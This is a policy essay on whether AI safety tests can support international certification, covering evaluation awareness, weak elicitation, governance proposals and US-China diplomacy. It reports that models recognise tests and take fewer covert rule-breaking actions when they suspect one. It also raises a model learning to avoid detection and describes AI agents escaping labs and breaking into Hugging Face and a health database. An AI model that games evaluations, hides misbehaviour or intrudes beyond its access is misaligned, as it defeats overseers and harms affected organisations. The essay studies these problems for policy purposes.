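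In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. They calculated how often each model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

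This is probably close to the best the models could do, because the researchers asked them directly. It doesn't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks, or whether they then act differently. Li and colleagues had to use public examples of real use, which may differ from what a company's customers send. A model could also have hidden its awareness by answering dishonestly.

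Models' written reasoning provides some evidence on these questions. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. In 2025, Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and OpenAI trained two models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Afterwards the models took far fewer covert actions, but their reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often. The researchers found that suspecting a test reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear outside the laboratory.

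The problem extends beyond the largest companies' products. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of evaluation awareness measured.

Reading a model's reasoning will miss some cases of test awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Several research groups have instead suppressed the internal signals that accompany this awareness and found that the model's behaviour changed. This check is promising, but for a closed model it needs deeper access than B's institute would probably get.

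METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A certifier that only counted violations would give the later model the better mark.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A safety certificate usually asserts that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but tests are much better at showing that a model has one. If a model breaks into a simulated network without access to the answers, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to elicit it.

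OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older record instead of deleting it.

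OpenAI investigated because the low score surprised it and made its product look bad. On a virology test, by contrast, a developer whose model scored low enough for a certificate would have little reason to tell the testers about two settings that might triple the result. Evaluators therefore need the time, money and technical help to try to raise the score themselves.

Strong elicitation can make results harder to compare, though. For one set of cyber tests, the UK institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that this understates their ability. When it removes the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it can no longer calculate a time horizon. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit. The test has no harder tasks to show where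 the model's ability ends.

Righetti considers a low score better evidence than a high one, because a model that answers test questions well may still be unable to cause real harm. This is compatible with the elicitation problem, which arises earlier, when testers try to establish whether the model truly can't answer. Both points are right, which makes test scores hard for B to rely on, since a high score may exaggerate the danger and a low one may conceal it.

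Testers could add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, better settings multiplied the score by 2.9. If A and B feared a similar error in a virology test with a 20% limit, they could require models to score below 7%. Nobody knows whether a figure from puzzle games applies to virology, and a margin that large would also exclude many harmless models. But it would at least place the burden of uncertainty on the developer rather than the public.

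### Whether to wait, set interim limits or certify precautions

People who accept this evidence still disagree about what governments should do. The case for waiting is that a bad certificate may be worse than none. If one party relaxes because another's model has passed a test that misses dangerous abilities, it is less safe than if it had remained suspicious. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' methods were not standardised and that their published results were often too vague to guide policy. If an international body adopted such methods now, they could become hard to replace.

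Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends no particular policy, but it gives advocates of delay a strong argument. It finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, as models have become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes. If this continues, however, a delay until the tests are mature could last indefinitely.

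The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, prefers to set imperfect limits and improve them. Its *AI risk thresholds*, written for the 2025 Paris summit, proposes that governments start by describing dangerous things an AI system could do, such as help to synthesise biological agents, replicate itself, or improve its own code. They would combine these descriptions with a limit on training computation and replace the descriptions with numbers where possible. CFG points to radiology and food safety, where experts have agreed on interim limits despite having little data.

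These precedents support acting under uncertainty, but they are easier cases. A radiologist may be unsure how much harm a small dose of radiation does but can measure the dose accurately, whereas AI evaluators are unsure of both the model's ability and the harm it could do. A threshold stated in words also leaves room for dispute. One evaluator could argue that the models in the laboratory trial did not help novices, because the completion rates were almost the same, and another could answer that the models had probably raised the chance of success by 40%.

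Governments would have to revise the limits quickly, too. In February 2026, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a committee that met once a year would find that models could complete tasks almost six times as long as at its previous meeting. A and B would both have to consent to each revision, and whichever had the better model would have a reason to delay.

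A third group would certify the precautions around a model instead of its abilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief of June 2025 offers the clearest basis for this. It lists several things that people can check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer uses and for what, where its training data came from, and whether it followed agreed procedures for testing and safeguards. Auditors could check these, software could keep records that are hard to falsify, and legal protection could help employees report false claims.

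For example, an auditor can confirm that A's developer gave testers the agreed access for six weeks, ran every required test, kept the filters on and guarded the weights. The auditor can do this without knowing exactly how good the model is at virology. Companies have already acted without such precise knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices make biological weapons. Treating an inconclusive result as a reason for caution makes a weak test much less dangerous.

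Certifying precautions still requires tests. Somebody has to test models to decide which need strong safeguards, unless every model above a certain size gets them. Testers also have to try to defeat the safeguards, and here too, failing to find a weakness is poor evidence that none exists.

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies test each model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose A's model scores 60% on a virology test without its filter and 2% with it. Ordinary users get the version that scores 2%, but someone who stole the weights would get the one that scores 60%. B would need to see both scores, because with only the lower one it would underestimate how much depends on A's security, and with only the higher one it would not know that the public version had any protection.

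On present evidence, certifying precautions is the most defensible of the three approaches. Interim thresholds are still useful for deciding when stricter precautions should begin, because taking strict precautions with a harmless model does far less harm than mistakenly declaring a dangerous one safe.

### Designs that could work with weak tests

The designs differ greatly in how much damage a bad test could do. The MIRI draft and Belfield's chip agreement depend least on tests, because their inspectors would mainly monitor chips. The scientists' proposed containment standard could also work without good tests of models, since an inspector can try to break out of a test environment without measuring the model inside. But an inspector's failure to break out doesn't prove that the environment is secure, just as an evaluator's failure to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

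The network of national institutes does not need good tests either, because it issues no certificates. It would need them if its members began to recognise one another's pass marks.

An IAIO certificate could be accurate even if A's regulator, though competent, used a virology test that missed half of a model's knowledge of the subject. The certificate would then give B a false sense of safety. The IAIO's standards would therefore have to set rules for how testers elicit a model's capabilities and require safeguards when a result was inconclusive.

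If the institution that the 22 leaders want raised a false alarm, the result would be little more than an unnecessary meeting of its members. Missing a threshold would be more serious, but the institution would at least not have declared the model safe.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on tests more than any other design does. If a halt requires proof of unacceptable risk, some dangerous models will get through because the tests don't bring out their full capabilities. If the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, they will seldom have good enough evidence, and the treaty will in practice nearly ban training above its threshold.

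## What the United States and China have accepted and refused

Weak tests limit what a certificate could establish, but the best models will get no international certificate unless the United States and China let someone examine them. The proposals take different approaches to the rivalry between the two countries, and some combine several. Each approach assumes something about how the two governments will behave.

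| Approach to rivals | Designs that use it | What it assumes about the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| Let every state join | Call by 22 leaders; UN roadmap of Camelli and de Mooij | They will accept rules from a body in which they are two voices among many |
| Start with a small group that others can join | IAIO; testing network; Belfield's agency; MIRI draft | A power left out at the start will want to come in later |
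| Reserve seats for leading states | IAIO; MIRI draft | A say in running the agency makes up for its scrutiny |
| Leave testing to each state | IAIO; testing network; Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Each will believe the other's testers |
| Put pressure on outsiders | IAIO; Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement; MIRI draft | Members control something that both need |

The small groups differ widely in membership. The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China, Belfield's agency would probably start with American allies, and the testing network has no Chinese member.

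### What Washington rejects

On 23 September 2026, two days after the 22 leaders published their call, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that China took the opposite position to the United States.

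Kratsios repeated the line on social media after the United States announced a dialogue with China, and added that his country rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The same article notes that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. On 19 November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

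These statements rule out more than foreign inspectors. An IAIO would judge American law against an international standard even if it never entered an American laboratory, and the institution that the 22 leaders want would also set standards. A reserved seat would not meet the objection, because Kratsios rejects the agency's authority no matter who runs it.

A president could abandon the American preference for voluntary arrangements and sign an international promise that American companies would submit to tests. He would probably still need Congress to pass a law requiring them to do so.

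The US administration rejects global governance but has negotiated with Beijing directly, so it does not object to every arrangement with a rival. The MIRI draft's two-member Council is closer in form to what Washington accepts than a UN agency would be, but much further away in substance, because it would stop both countries from training new frontier models.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

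China supports global governance of AI and has founded an organisation for it. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, the Chinese foreign minister put the number of founding states at 38, none of them from the G7 or the EU.

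UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO has no testing role. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, lists the functions in its founding agreement, and they don't include certification or site inspections either. WAICO will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries build skills, and encourage research and open-source software. It will also align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, and support the UN's work on AI. It covers only civilian uses.

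The agreement also lacks some of what a testing body would need. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, points out in Kommersant that the agreement creates no permanent, independent source of scientific expertise. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. If WAICO tested a model and its developer's government called the test unfair, nobody would have the authority to rule on the complaint.

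Members could add a testing body later, because the agreement lets WAICO's Council create subsidiary bodies. Each member has one vote, and the Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founders ratified, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes would be enough if only those 26 came and all voted. Under these rules the members could create a testing body against China's wishes, but they would need China's help to run it, since China hosts the organisation and most of the frontier developers in member countries are based there.

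WAICO reserves no seat for China, although the IAIO proposal predicted that leading states would insist on one. China's influence has other sources. Money may also bring influence, since WAICO can accept contributions from companies and individuals if the Council approves. Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and does not require a public register of gifts. Those omissions would be a serious fault in an organisation that tested its donors' models.

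The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify, according to Xinhua. The ministry promised to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

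WAICO therefore has a role like the IAEA's in promoting a technology, but it does not carry out inspections. Like the UN's scientific panel, which China also supports, it could not ask to examine a Chinese model.

WAICO may still affect testing indirectly. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. If dozens of governments bought Chinese systems and adopted the technical standards that came with them, those standards might include evaluation methods. An agency founded later by other states would have to persuade those governments to switch.

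### What the two have agreed with each other

The bilateral talks began with the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices for doing this. He thought the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026).

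At their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese foreign ministry gave much the same account, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use.

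An incident channel could help even if nobody tested AI models. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in country A and enters the network of a power company in country B, whose engineers see an attack coming from A. If A's officials call first, say it was an accident and describe the agent's methods, B can block the agent and has some reason to believe them. If B discovers the intrusion first, the same explanation will sound like an excuse. In either case, B has only A's word that nobody ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls a hotline a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

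The channel was not yet working by 16 November, and the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Testing became part of the talks on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. He was describing what he hoped the next summit would advance, not an agreement the two countries had reached.

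The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November seems to have produced an agreement on military AI but none on testing. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said that a major achievement was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no result on testing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on safety, but an aggregator's summary is weak evidence that the two leaders adopted any rule on evaluation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami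 in mid-December.

The military agreement covers a field that the IAIO, WAICO and the UN's scientific panel all leave out. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector could examine a targeting model for months without learning whether an officer had approved a particular strike.

### From comparing methods to opening a model

In the table, exchanging testing practices comes several steps before letting a third party test a closed model. Each step gives B better evidence and places a greater burden on A.

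| Step | What A gives up | What B learns |
|---|---|---|
| The institutes exchange methods | Knowledge of how its scientists build and run tests | How A's tests are supposed to work |
| Both run one test on the same open-weight model | Some evidence of how skilled its testers are | Whether A's testers are competent |
| A reports scores for its closed models | A public or private claim about its best models | What A says they can do |
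| A's testers put B's questions to a closed model | The chance to prepare for the questions | A score on unfamiliar questions, if A's testers are honest |
| A third party tests the closed model | Control over who uses the model and how | A score that does not rest on A's word |

Bessent's speech concerned the first step, which a government can take without showing anyone a model. Neither side has publicly agreed to the last step. A treaty would also require the third party's result to change what A is allowed to do.

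Even the first step could expose something valuable, because a method for bringing out a model's full ability in a test may also make the model more useful outside it. OpenAI nearly tripled one model's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings, and a similar discovery about hacking tasks would help an attacker. A and B might therefore share the parts of their methods that make scores comparable, such as the number of attempts and the rules for counting successes, but keep their best techniques to themselves. B would then not know how hard A had tried to bring out a model's full ability.

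Both sides also need testers to send to the meeting. The American centre is the obvious choice for Washington, although its instructions include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. China has no single institute like the British one, but several Chinese research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Another member of the association, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, works under the industry ministry and could probably run tests for the government.

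Chinese regulators already require a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, so China is more used to compulsory checks before release than the United States is. But those checks deal largely with what a model says, including about politics, and a regulator skilled at them may know little about virology. For B, the Chinese bodies' independence would be as doubtful as that of an American centre whose officials were moving to the White House.

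### Rival coalitions

Several proposals would use access to chips to bring in reluctant states. The United States withholds chips from China to stay ahead, not to secure safety tests. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would face the same restrictions. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, a state could regain access by complying with the agency's rules.

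The threat may also be weakening. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is wrong, an agency that relied on chips would have less and less to offer Beijing.

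Events have also cast doubt on the idea that outsiders will eventually join a founding group. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The partners, which include the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, belong to an American initiative called Pax Silica. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. China's own group, WAICO, is open to every state, but no G7 member has joined.

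Competition between Pax Silica, the American coalition, and the Chinese-led WAICO makes a neutral tester harder to find. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. The WAICO agreement doesn't forbid joining both, but Sytnik reports that Washington has a draft warning that states could lose their place in Pax Silica if they also join a competing Chinese system. Singapore, whose scientists ran many of the testing network's exercises, belongs to Pax Silica and is considering an invitation to WAICO. It has the skills to serve as the tester, and both powers might accept it, but if it has to choose a side, it will look much less neutral to the other.

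Kenya may be the best example of a state that has kept its options open. It belongs to the testing network, helped found WAICO and signed the 22 leaders' call. But its institute has not yet run models in the network's exercises, so it would need help before it could test a model for two governments that distrust each other.

### Waiting for the two powers, or starting without them

A pessimistic reading of this record is that rivals will admit a neutral tester only when each fears the other's accidents more than it fears leaks. A hypothetical example shows why this could take a long time. Suppose country A thinks there is a 10% chance that the tester would leak its secrets, and that a leak would cost it $100 billion, for an expected cost of $10 billion. In return, the tester would examine country B's models, which might prevent an accident in B from harming A. If such an accident would cost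 A $500 billion, the tester must reduce its probability by more than two percentage points before A gains from the bargain.

Suppose instead that B is behind, and that a leak would cost it only $20 billion. If the other figures stay the same, B gains if the tester reduces the probability of an accident in A by more than 0.4 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the leading state is likely to be the last to agree. Bessent said in May that talks were possible because the United States was in the lead. His remark doesn't contradict this, because a government that is ahead is more comfortable talking but also has more to lose from an inspection.

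The events of 2026 partly support the view that accidents bring rivals together, although accidents did not start the dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments had already planned to talk in May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September they agreed on a channel for incidents. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database.

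A frightened government may not cooperate, though the pessimistic argument treats fear as a reason to do so. When Bessent described Chinese models as dangerous because people were using them in cyberattacks, he concluded that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and he did not ask for inspections. A bad accident in one country might likewise lead the other to cut contact, build faster or attack the laboratory responsible.

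Designers can also reduce the risk of leaks, which the argument treats as fixed. In the example, if the chance of a leak fell from 10% to 1%, A would need a reduction in accident risk of only 0.2 percentage points. Confidential computing might one day reduce the risk of leaks that much. More immediately, a neutral body could begin by checking how well laboratories contain their models, which would put fewer secrets at risk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but an agreement on containment checks would require much less than such a treaty.

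Alternatively, other states could start without the United States and China. Most of them have no frontier models, so they have few secrets to lose. They could agree on methods, train evaluators, choose pass marks and decide what happens when two institutes disagree. This work takes years, and the American and Chinese governments would benefit from having it already done if they became frightened. If the founders included states from both WAICO and the testing network, neither power could easily dismiss the result as its rival's project. South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan have already signed both the WAICO agreement and the leaders' call.

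Such a group would have no right to test American developers' closed models, but it might gain access to some of them through trade. If the EU required an outside test before a frontier model went on sale, American developers would have to accept the test or give up the European market. But the White House delayed British access to new models simply by asking developers, and it could also ask them to refuse the European test. If they did, the group's members would go without the models, which might hurt the members more than it hurt the developers.

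Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whereas the best American models are closed. A body that tested only models it could download might publish many dangers in Chinese models and almost none in American ones. The Chinese government would have good reason to call the findings biased, even if they were all correct.

Starting without the United States and China is still the better plan, because the preparatory work is useful whether or not they join, and waiting would leave them nothing to join. But the founders would have to address the bias from the beginning. They could ask every frontier developer for the same access and publish the refusals next to the test results, so that readers would not assume a closed model with no score had no problems.
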